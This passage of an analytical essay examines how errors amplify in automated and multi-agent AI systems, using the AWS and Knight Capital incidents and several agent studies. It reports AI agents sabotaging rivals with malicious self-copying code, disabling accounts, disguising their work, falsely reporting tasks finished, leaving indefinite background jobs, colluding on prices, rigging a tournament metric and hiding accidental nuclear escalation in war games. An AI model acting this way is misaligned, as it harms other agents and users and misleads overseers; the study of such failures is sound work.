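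DynamoDB's main address in the region no longer pointed to any servers, and no Enactor could apply another list until engineers repaired the records by hand. The failure occurred because the slow Enactor relied on an outdated check. A second check at the moment of writing would probably have prevented it. Redundancy also contributed, because a single Enactor would have had no other Enactor to race against.

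Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. The outage lasted almost twelve more hours, mainly because the recovery overloaded other systems and two of them entered feedback loops.

In the first, the system that manages AWS's physical servers was trying to renew its leases, which are temporary records of the servers under its control. It needs DynamoDB for this, so many leases expired while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB came back, there were so many leases to renew that attempts timed out before the system could complete them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. This kind of loop is hard to escape. Suppose a manager handles 100 requests a minute and each request expires after five minutes. A queue of 400 clears in four minutes, before any request expires. If the queue stays at 2,000, each request waits 20 minutes and expires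 before its turn, so the manager works at full speed and renews nothing. AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting new work and restarting the managers, which emptied the queues. All the leases were restored about 75 minutes later.

The second loop resembles the incident with the two maintenance agents. AWS's load balancers distribute traffic among servers, and a health-check system takes unresponsive servers out of service. That morning, it was testing new servers before their network settings had reached them. Healthy servers failed a check, passed the next one and failed again. The constant switching overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks, which caused it to remove still more capacity. Engineers stopped the loop at 9:36 a.m. by turning off automatic removal, and the healthy servers returned to service. AWS has since promised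 to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove this way.

SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), an opinion article by Joe Vaccaro of the network equipment company Cisco, describes a similar pattern in two other incidents from 2025. At Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, a permissions change caused a database query to return duplicate results. Another program turned these into a valid but oversized file, and a third correctly enforced its size limit by rejecting the file. In Microsoft's Azure Front Door service, cleaning up faulty data triggered a dormant bug elsewhere. Vaccaro argues that the separate systems in the AWS outage were also working correctly. That goes too far, since AWS blames a latent defect, but he is right that testing one Enactor alone would not have revealed the defect.

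### Old code on one server

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened.

The old code, Power Peg, broke a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It stopped when a counter showed it had traded enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody reviewed the installation.

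When the market opened, the reused setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that those orders were complete, but this information did not reach the server. Over 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, an average of nearly 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

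Knight had disconnected the counter, a feedback loop that would have stopped the process. Each trade therefore repeated the same mistake, but it did not make the next trade larger, unlike the price changes in the book example. The closest thing to an amplifying loop was the response of Knight's engineers. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

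Knight had chances to catch the fault. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. The previous October, one of Knight's trading desks had used leftover test data to make real offers and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without considering whether its other systems needed better controls.

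As with Ariane 5, engineers had reused something that was safe only under conditions that no longer held. The SEC concluded that the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The case is better evidence for this claim about speed than for the premise about interaction, because one firm's server could do the damage without another program reacting to it.

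### Why the losses stayed limited

| Case | Mechanism | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book prices, 2011 | Amplification | At least ten days | Profnath's price dropped |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Amplification | About 20 minutes | A five-second pause, probably, and the return of buyers |
| AWS outage, 2025 | A race over shared state, then amplification | 14½ hours | Repairs by engineers |
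| Knight Capital, 2012 | A reused component | 45 minutes | Knight stopped sending orders |

None of these cases was a conflict in the strict sense of a damaging fight that every side had reason to avoid. The Enactors served the same company and purpose, so their failure was miscoordination. Knight's server was not acting against anyone, and some other traders got better prices because of it. The booksellers were rivals, but neither harmed the other by raising its price. In the Flash Crash, traders sold to reduce their own risk. Sarao did set out to deceive others that day, but he did it for profit, so his spoofing was not a fight that every side had reason to avoid.

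The losses were also limited, for different reasons in each case. Nobody had to buy the book. Shares in sound companies kept their underlying value through the Flash Crash, which gave buyers a reason to return, and the exchanges could cancel the worst trades. Knight lost about 7 per cent of the value of its unwanted positions. It had no working automatic limit, and a group of investors saved it from bankruptcy, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*.

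The AWS outage was limited largely by the system's design. Servers that were already running stayed healthy, and customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use them. But some of the boundaries between regions failed. Customers worldwide had trouble logging in to Redshift, a data analysis service, for about an hour and a half because a defect made every region depend on a program in Northern Virginia. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned but then locked out legitimate users, because its designers had prepared for the account-checking system failing to respond but not for it returning wrong information.

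These cases show that interaction can turn a minor fault into a serious failure, but they are poor evidence of how often it does. They are famous because they went badly, and nobody counts the faults that fade away. In the year before the Flash Crash, traders made only two single-day E-mini sales at least as large as the one involved in the crash, and neither caused a similar crash. One crash in three sales is too small a sample to estimate *a*, the fraction of surviving faults that interaction amplifies.

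AI agents could produce similar loops. Vaccaro describes an invented scenario in which three agents manage the same database. When it slows down, one doubles its capacity, a second sees waste and starts cutting capacity, and a third sends more traffic through it. The database is down within two minutes. Vaccaro also warns that an agent often cannot tell whether another agent's action was deliberate or a mistake, so two agents may keep undoing each other's work. If each exactly reverses the other, the gain is 1, as in a tit-for-tat feud. If each overcorrects, the gain is greater than 1.

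Eisen could work out the booksellers' multipliers from a few days of prices because the multipliers never changed. An agent that judges each situation afresh has no fixed multiplier, so to estimate the gain in a group of such agents, researchers have to introduce an error and measure how much of it returns through the loop.

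## How errors spread among language-model agents

Language-model agents mostly communicate in ordinary sentences. An error can therefore spread when one agent writes something false, or leaves something out, and others act on what they read. Suppose a company is moving its bookings records to a new server. Its policy is to delete the old copy after the move, once an engineer has confirmed that the new copy is complete. Four agents share the work:

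1. The first agent summarises the policy as "delete the old copy after the move", which drops the instruction about the engineer.
2. The second agent could open the policy but accepts the summary and schedules the deletion for midnight.
3. At midnight the third agent acts on the schedule and deletes the old copy.
4. The third agent then writes in the log that it deleted the copy in line with policy, so a record now supports the mistake.
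5. The fourth agent, a reviewer, asks whether an engineer confirmed the new copy. The others reply that the summary, the schedule and the log all agree, and the reviewer drops the question.

The summary, the schedule and the log seem to be three independent sources that contradict the reviewer, but the schedule and the log only repeat the summary. Checking the policy would have exposed the mistake at any stage. Each new record makes that check seem less necessary, and after midnight it is too late to save the old copy.

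### How far one error spreads

A branching model, of the kind that epidemiologists use for infections, shows when such a chain dies out. Let R be the average number of further uncaught errors that each uncaught error causes. R is the loop gain of a chain that can branch. One error causes R others on average, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the original error, is

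1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

When R is 0.8, the expected total is five errors.

When R is 1.2, the sum grows without limit. Many chains still die out, because the first few errors may cause no others. A chain dies out only if every branch does. If the number of errors each error causes follows a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counting independent chance events, the probability *q* that a chain dies out therefore satisfies *q* = e^(R(*q* − 1)). For R = 1.2, *q* ≈ 0.69, so about 31 per cent of chains grow without limit.

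The chains that die out at R = 1.2 contain 5.7 errors on average, close to the five expected at R = 0.8. A developer who sees a few small incidents die out therefore learns little about whether R is above or below 1. Even at R = 1.2, three incidents in a row would all die out about a third of the time.

R, the average number of new uncaught errors that each error leads to, depends on how many agents read each output, how often they build on its errors and how often checks catch the new errors. If three agents read each output, each builds on an error half the time, and checks catch one new error in five, R is 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. With two readers, R would be 0.8. With three, checks would have to catch nearly half of the new errors to bring R down to 0.8.

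The model assumes that R is constant, that errors spread independently and that there are always more agents or tasks to reach. In a group of five agents, an error soon has no new agents to reach. R probably rises once several records repeat an error, and it drops to zero if an engineer stops the system. The 31 per cent figure also depends on the Poisson distribution. If each error had exactly three readers, and each reader passed it on 40 per cent of the time, the figure would be 44 per cent. The model counts a misspelt name and a deleted database as one error each, so it describes how errors spread but not how much harm they do.

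### What goes wrong in agent teams

The main studies of agent teams classify failures and do not estimate R, but they show how often agents check each other's work and what happens when they don't. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 transcripts from seven open-source multi-agent systems for programming, mathematics or general tasks. The systems failed at between 41 and 86.7 per cent of their tasks. Six experts studied about 150 transcripts and identified 14 kinds of failure, and a language model then labelled the whole collection.

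| Group | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), not following the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

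Ignoring another agent's input accounted for only 1.9 per cent of failures, and withholding information for less than 1 per cent, but these labels can understate how much a missing fact matters. In one transcript, a supervising agent gave a second agent an email address and told it to log in to a phone app. The second agent looked up the app's documentation, which specified a phone number as the username. It tried the email address anyway and reported only that the login details were wrong. The supervisor didn't ask why, and the task failed after repeated attempts.

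Systems with a reviewing agent generally had fewer failures, but many reviewers made only superficial checks. ChatDev, whose agents play the roles in a software company, produced a chess program that compiled and passed review. The program failed when it ran because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess.

Cemri and colleagues also tried repairing ChatDev, where the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the agent playing the chief executive had agreed. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points. Checking the program against the original goal raised it by 15.6 points. Both repairs kept the original model, so the model alone had not caused all the failures.

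The results were less consistent in a mathematics system called AG2. Cemri and colleagues compared a clearer prompt, which included a verification step, with a new arrangement of three agents in which only a verifier could end the discussion. With GPT-4, the prompt helped but the new arrangement made no significant difference, while both helped with GPT-4o. Developers therefore have to test the safeguards again when they change the model. These models are now old, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current systems.

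### Claims that no agent checks

More recent models still rarely question each other. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents built on models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent acted for a different principal, had its own documents, tools and passwords, and could reach the others only by message. The researchers identified 20 kinds of failure from more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, which ranged from legal work to auctions. They sorted these failures into four groups: finding and using other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and acting faithfully for the principal.

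No agent in these runs was found going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they did not reopen a document or rerun a query. One lead agent received quotations from websites, opened none of the sites, and wrote in its report, "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions".

False claims that something is unavailable spread in the same way. When its usual browsing tool was off, one agent reported that it had no web access, although it could have retrieved web pages with a short script. The whole team tends to accept such a report and stop trying. In an antitrust case, the lead agent's report listed an expert's statement and a spreadsheet as "not provided", although other agents had both and the lead agent had never contacted them. Anyone who relied on that report would have had written support for a false claim.

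Noticing a problem was often not enough to stop an error from spreading. A shopping agent saw that a merchant's claim about restocking in 18 days conflicted with a warehouse list of available units, but still gave up the purchase. In a software release, a security agent marked a package as malicious and called for a block, but it had no authority to stop the release, and the agent in charge shipped it.

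Automatic labelling found no source checks in 2,500 runs. This would put the true rate below about 1 in 800 if every run had offered a clear chance to check a source and the runs had been independent. The evidence is weaker than that because only one agent could reach the source in some scenarios, and the labelling may have missed some checks. Shekkizhar and colleagues claim to show which failures occur, not how often. They did see claims verified where the scenario's rules forced it, for example when an automatic comparison rejected two results because they differed.

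Agents do better when contradictory reports are already in front of them. In one test from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, but the reports overlapped enough to expose the lies eventually. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. When lies were frequent, Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent. An agent can compare two reports without taking any extra action, but it has to decide to reopen a source. This may explain why the same generation of models can catch false reports in one test and accept them in another.

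### An exchange that ran for nine days

Agents can also keep each other busy without anyone making a false claim. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email, a chat service, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

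A false alarm led researchers to try to create a real loop between two agents. An owner had panicked and shut down one of two agents that seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. For the test, someone who did not own the agents Ash and Flux told them to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

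The instruction called for one reply to every message, which fixed the gain at exactly 1, so the conversation could continue but not multiply. The exchange used fewer than 7,000 tokens a day. By comparison, a group of agents that Anthropic set to look for software flaws used 27 million tokens. The side effects of the exchange are more troubling. Without being asked, the two agents designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux started a background job that would check for new messages indefinitely.

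Agents also left permanent processes running in simpler tests. When a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file, Ash started two scripts with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed the problems but left both scripts running. In several other cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed they had not. Another agent could easily believe such a report and assume the work had been done.

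In one test in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Flux mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy's. Another agent, Ash, worked out what was happening but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion on its own and ended the conversation. Because the researchers were looking for weaknesses, the paper is good evidence that such loops can happen, but not of how common they are.

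### Facts that get lost along the way

An instruction can disappear from a chain of agents even if each agent passes on nearly everything. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite tested whether the model could still answer factual questions about the original. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost roughly 6 per cent of what remained.

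GPT-3.5 is an old model, and asking for a new style makes distortion more likely, so a current agent passing on an instruction would probably lose much less. But small losses accumulate. If each step loses 1 per cent, a chain of 50 steps loses about 40 per cent.

Groups can also fail to use facts that their members already have. Psychologists study this in people using "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong choice. Suppose four agents must choose between suppliers A and B. All of them know three facts in favour of A, and each also knows a different fact in favour of B. Together they have four facts for B and three for A, but each agent sees three for A and only one for B.

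Anthropic gave tasks of this kind to groups of four agents, with 400 trials for each model. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, worse than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the models could interpret the evidence, but the groups failed to pool it. Members of human groups often never mention facts that only they know, or stop pressing them once the others agree.

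These results make it harder to say how much agents should trust each other. More scepticism would protect an agent from a lying scout, but one agent with the decisive fact would then find it harder to persuade the other three. Anthropic points out that people rely on institutions such as courts and peer review to balance trust and scepticism, and that agents have no equivalent yet.

### Why agents built on one model fail together

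Agents that run on the same model share its training, and often their instructions and tools too, so they tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. This is a common-cause failure, like that of Ariane 5's two guidance units. Even the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared mistakes, and copies of one model have more in common than those programs did.

Anthropic found that its agents often made similar choices. When 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time, 18 named their separate versions of the code "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents could build anything impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer, which is a program that draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

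A habit that is harmless in one agent can become a serious fault when many agents make the same choice. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they started programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. This might have got a single agent's jobs through sooner, but together the agents made 2.4 million requests in one run, and the system accepted only 117 jobs. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

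Similar choices are not quite the same as similar errors, and the test conditions made similar choices likely. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different histories and run on different models, but it still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

Shared errors also reduce the benefit of majority voting. Suppose three agents are each wrong about 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. If they always make the same errors, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so the extra agents add nothing. Now suppose that 5 per cent of questions mislead all three agents and the rest of their errors are independent. The majority is then wrong about 5.8 per cent of the time, and adding more agents of the same kind cannot bring that below 5 per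 cent.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates in which agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Among failed debates, teams built on one model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more often failed to recover from a mistake. Pitre and colleagues suggest that single-model teams coordinate easily but share blind spots. A company that mixes models so that its agents are less likely to make the same mistakes may therefore have more misunderstandings between them.

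### When review and debate reduce errors

Agents often do better in groups, although the evidence so far suggests they should do worse. Pitre and colleagues ran 7,300 tasks on openly available models, most of them much smaller than the leading commercial ones. They compared the majority's answer before discussion with the group's final answer. The table shows the share of correct answers at each point, calculated from their figures.

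| Task | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 7% | 63% |
| Questions that combine several documents (HotpotQA) | 41% | 61% |
| Harder questions of the same type (MuSiQue) | 21% | 36% |
| General knowledge | 54% | 66% |
| Financial calculations | 37% | 48% |
| Ethical judgements | 71% | 62% |
| All tasks | 39% | 56% |

Discussion corrected a wrong majority in 20.7 per cent of debates and overturned a correct one in 3.6 per cent, so exchanges between agents do not always spread errors faster than they remove them. The comparison does not prove that a group is worth the extra computation, however, because one agent given the same extra time might also have improved. Cemri and colleagues note that agent teams often gain very little over a single agent or over picking the best of several attempts.

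Answers to the medical questions improved most, and Pitre and colleagues describe those discussions as more evidence-based. The ethical judgements got worse. In nearly 29 per cent of the ethics debates, an agent in the minority started with the correct answer but failed to change the result, while a correct minority won in about 2 per cent. Across all tasks, correct minorities lost more than twice as often as they won.

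Of 500 successful debates, meaning those that ended with the right answer, 91 per cent contained at least one error. Faulty reasoning appeared in 35 per cent of successful debates and the same share of failed ones. Agents agreed too early in 20 per cent of successful debates and 71 per cent of failed ones, and kept to a wrong framing of the question in 8 per cent and 60 per cent respectively. Part of these differences follows from the definitions, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer must have failed to correct it. But the equal rates of faulty reasoning suggest that what happens after a mistake matters more than whether an agent makes one.

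Agents that agreed too soon were 1.6 times as likely as those in comparable debates to ignore a correction, and 2.8 times as likely to ignore the result of a tool such as a calculator. Pitre and colleagues caution that this does not show that early agreement was the cause. They also found that agents grew more confident during a debate even when they were wrong, so a reviewer that trusts the most confident agent may make matters worse.

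Access to evidence helped much more than extra agents. On the two sets of questions that require combining documents, letting agents search for information cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference, because the larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority. In the branching model, a search catches errors by bringing in information from outside the group. An extra agent may catch some errors, but it can also pass them on.

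Leaving out discussion does not solve the problem. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two groups of agents that estimated probabilities. In one, mutual criticism wiped out a correct minority view. In the other, the agents worked in sequence without criticising each other, and the later ones produced a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

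Review works best when agents can test a claim and do not have to build on each other's work. In Anthropic's search for software flaws, 45 agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. The group found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working alone. This comparison overstates the group's advantage, because the group used about four times as many tokens and could search more of the code. Within the same parts of the code, agents found about as many flaws per token either way. Still, the search showed that many agents can cooperate without one agent's mistake ruining another's work.

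Building a game was harder because each part of the program had to fit the others. In groups of 80, agents running Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes in twelve hours and completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided such conflicts mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed most of their changes. Having agents work more separately therefore effectively reduces conflicting changes, but it gives up much of the benefit of working together.

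Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, explain that programming errors are unusually easy to find quickly because a computer can test a program automatically. In law, a qualified person has to assess the work. A long-range plan has no correct answer to compare it with, so early errors affect every later step. Another agent's intentions are at least as hard to verify.

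## When agents take interference for hostility

An agent that finds its work has been undone has to guess why. A crash, another agent with different instructions, or an attack may all leave the same traces. The argument's third premise, that some amplified errors become action against other agents, depends on how often agents guess that they are under attack and what they do next. In Jervis's spiral model, governments wrongly infer hostility, and an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 shows language-model agents doing the same.

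### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic modelled the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Each run had three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held a program's server-side code, written in Python. Each agent had instructions to rewrite this code in another language, but the agents' target languages differed (in one run they were Rust, TypeScript and Go), so they could not all succeed. At the start, none of them knew the others existed. Anthropic did 120 runs with each model and watched each run for four hours.

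With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and began increasingly aggressive sabotage of the other agents. Some agents wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' processes. Others disabled their rivals' accounts or released malicious code that could copy itself.

Disguise made the conflicts worse. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its version look like a rival's so that the rival's monitoring would leave it alone. Some agents made malicious code look like another agent's work. In a group of three, this could easily lead the victim to retaliate against the wrong agent.

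Some agents did consider that they might be harming colleagues. A Mythos Preview agent noted that it could revoke the others' access, but called this "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It then weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable. So an agent can suspect its opponent is innocent and still see a reason to lock it out.

### The fault and the false belief

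The fault in this experiment was in the instructions. If they had been compatible, the agents would have had no reason to fight over the language. Two managers at a real company could easily make the same mistake by each assigning an agent to the same program without telling the other.

The agents made a separate error in believing that they were hostile to each other. A colleague with different instructions would have interfered with their work in much the same way as a saboteur. If the agents had considered this, they could have stopped and asked, and the clash might only have wasted some work.

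The mistaken belief that another agent is hostile becomes true once one agent sabotages the other. The victim is then right to think that it faces a hostile agent, and its logs contain the evidence. One wrong guess can therefore start a fight that continues because the agents' later observations are accurate. By the second hour, an agent that carefully checked the facts would probably find good grounds to retaliate.

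An agent may also lock out a colleague when it thinks an attack is unlikely. Suppose an agent loses 10 points if it fails to respond to a real attacker, 2 if it locks out an innocent colleague, and none if it locks out a real attacker. If the probability of an attack is *p*, the agent loses an average of 10*p* points by waiting and 2(1 − *p*) by locking the colleague out. The lockout is the better choice whenever *p* is above one in six. If the agent could quickly undo an attacker's damage, so that it lost only 1 point by failing to respond, the threshold would rise to two in three. The same suspicion can therefore lead to a lockout in one system and a question in another. In Anthropic's experiment, the agent that considered revoking access had full administrator rights, and its rivals could lock it out too.

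The false belief helps explain why the agents turned to sabotage before they tried to settle their disagreement. It doesn't explain the whole conflict, because they would have wanted different languages even with accurate beliefs.

Anthropic deliberately gave the agents incompatible goals, so the experiment cannot show how often such a collision would happen by accident. It therefore cannot be used to estimate *b*, the fraction of amplified faults that lead to conflict. It is much better evidence of what agents do after they collide.

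### Truces and other endings

Some runs ended by force, when one agent locked the others out. Others ended in passivity, when all but one agent refused to continue, or in a truce, when all three agreed on how to resolve the matter. The rest were still unsettled after four hours.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, with dozens still unresolved when time ran out. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

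Agents that made peace had typically recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Many left written apologies alongside the code. They removed their malicious programs, explained the conflict and asked for a person to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly".

The 98 per cent figure measures how often Mythos 5 agents made peace, including after a fight. They also began by assuming hostility, and in some runs one of them won by force before reversing the lockout and agreeing to a truce. Peace after a fight is good enough when someone can restore the damaged files, but if the agents had been managing a power supply, a truce after an hour might have come too late.

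In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a tournament in which they compared how well each language's version performed and let the winner keep the codebase. This resembles Clifton's suggestion that two sides can draw lots for a prize they cannot divide. The tournament also gave the agents a new way to compete. In one run, the Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and conceded gracefully.

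The agents that conceded abandoned their users' instructions under an agreement no user had approved. A user might well have chosen Rust too, but might also have preferred another language for reasons a speed test could not measure. Users may find an agent that negotiates away its task nearly as unwelcome as one that fights. The agents that stopped and asked a person avoided both problems.

Agents that cooperate easily may also collude. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents compete as sellers with the same wholesale costs. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

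Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), warns developers against treating either collusion or conflict as the only danger. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently coordinated a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was collusion rather than conflict, because the agents acted together against an outside party.

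### Whether capability helps

The newer Claude models ended their conflicts sooner and more peacefully, which suggests that the problem might fade as models improve, but Anthropic is more cautious. Mythos-class models often locked out the other agents before resolving the conflict constructively, and a model that is better at carrying out plans can also use force faster. Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to a repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

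Greater capability can therefore help an agent both do damage and reach a truce faster. The faster model is probably safer if a lockout is easy to reverse, but its truce helps much less if the first serious action is irreversible.

Comparing generations of models also mixes the effects of capability and training. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude on business tasks and to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated competition between businesses. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Mythos 5's readiness to make peace may similarly owe as much to its training as to its general ability.

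Anderson also expects that rewarding agents for completing tasks in training will make them overeager, so that increasingly subtle mistakes could set off conflicts, even in settings meant to be cooperative. This is a forecast, but if it is right, it would make premise 3 more plausible for small faults, because an agent that will do almost anything to finish its task would start a fight over a slight obstruction.

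Every run of the codebase experiment used three copies of the same model, which may have made it easier for them to make peace. An agent can predict a copy of itself fairly well by considering what it would do in the same situation, but this method could be badly wrong about a model from another developer.

### Simulated nuclear crises

War games give some idea of how different models judge each other. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and took little account of the kind of opponent they faced. Both studies used models that are now old.

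In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead two fictional nuclear powers in 21 multi-turn games, including one game for each model against itself. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action. They chose at the same time, and their actions did not have to match their announcements. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a severity score of up to 1,000, but the models could not see the scores.

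Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or anything stronger, there was a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation, that an accident would make the action one to three steps more severe. Only the model whose action had changed learned that it was unintended. These accidents could only make the crisis worse, whereas random mistakes in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma sometimes end a feud.

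Accidents happened on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although Payne had prompted them to consider saying so. Some reasoned that keeping quiet could help them. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and called this a "madman" window.

The models usually mistook an opponent's accident for a deliberate act. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 correctly observed that Claude's announcements were unreliable but attributed this to a "consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, psychologists' term for explaining people's actions by their character while overlooking their circumstances.

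GPT-5.2 launched all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of the accident rule. In one game it chose a final nuclear warning, which the rule raised by one step. In the other it chose several tactical strikes, "strictly limited to military targets", which the rule raised by three steps. Some of the paper's footnotes describe these launches as GPT-5.2's choice. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in a game where Payne had told both players that whoever hesitated would face annihilation.

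The models may not have been wrong to assume intent. At the highest levels of escalation, Claude's actions went beyond its announcements 60 per cent of the time. Accidents affected at most about 15 per cent of actions at those levels, so at least three-quarters of Claude's excesses were probably deliberate. An opponent that treated every excess as deliberate would have been right most of the time. Saying that an excess was an accident would not have solved the problem by itself, because players have the incentive to misrepresent that Fearon described. The opponent would have needed evidence that a dishonest player could not fake, such as a record kept by a neutral party.

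Charitable guesses could be just as harmful. Claude repeatedly and deliberately went beyond its stated intentions, but GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude either misjudged how others would react or could not control its own escalation, and GPT-5.2 lost decisively. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained of the three models and lost all four games against the other two.

With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of eight games and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. A developer who tested it only in open-ended games would have learned little about how it behaves when time is running out. Its opponents also had trouble predicting this behavior. In both games that ended with GPT-5.2 launching an all-out strike by accident, Gemini had predicted an action far milder than even the one GPT-5.2 had intended.

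At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. But the rules rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more severe action generally gained territory. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so no settlement could have left both with more territory, and much of the escalation therefore does not count as conflict in the strict sense. The handling of accidents is stronger evidence for premise 3, because the opponent interpreted a random disturbance as an act of aggression.

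### Are the models only playing a part?

A model trained on a lot of writing about Cold War strategy may respond to a simulated crisis the way a leader in that writing would. If so, its choices are better evidence of the genre's conventions than of how an agent would act in a real dispute.

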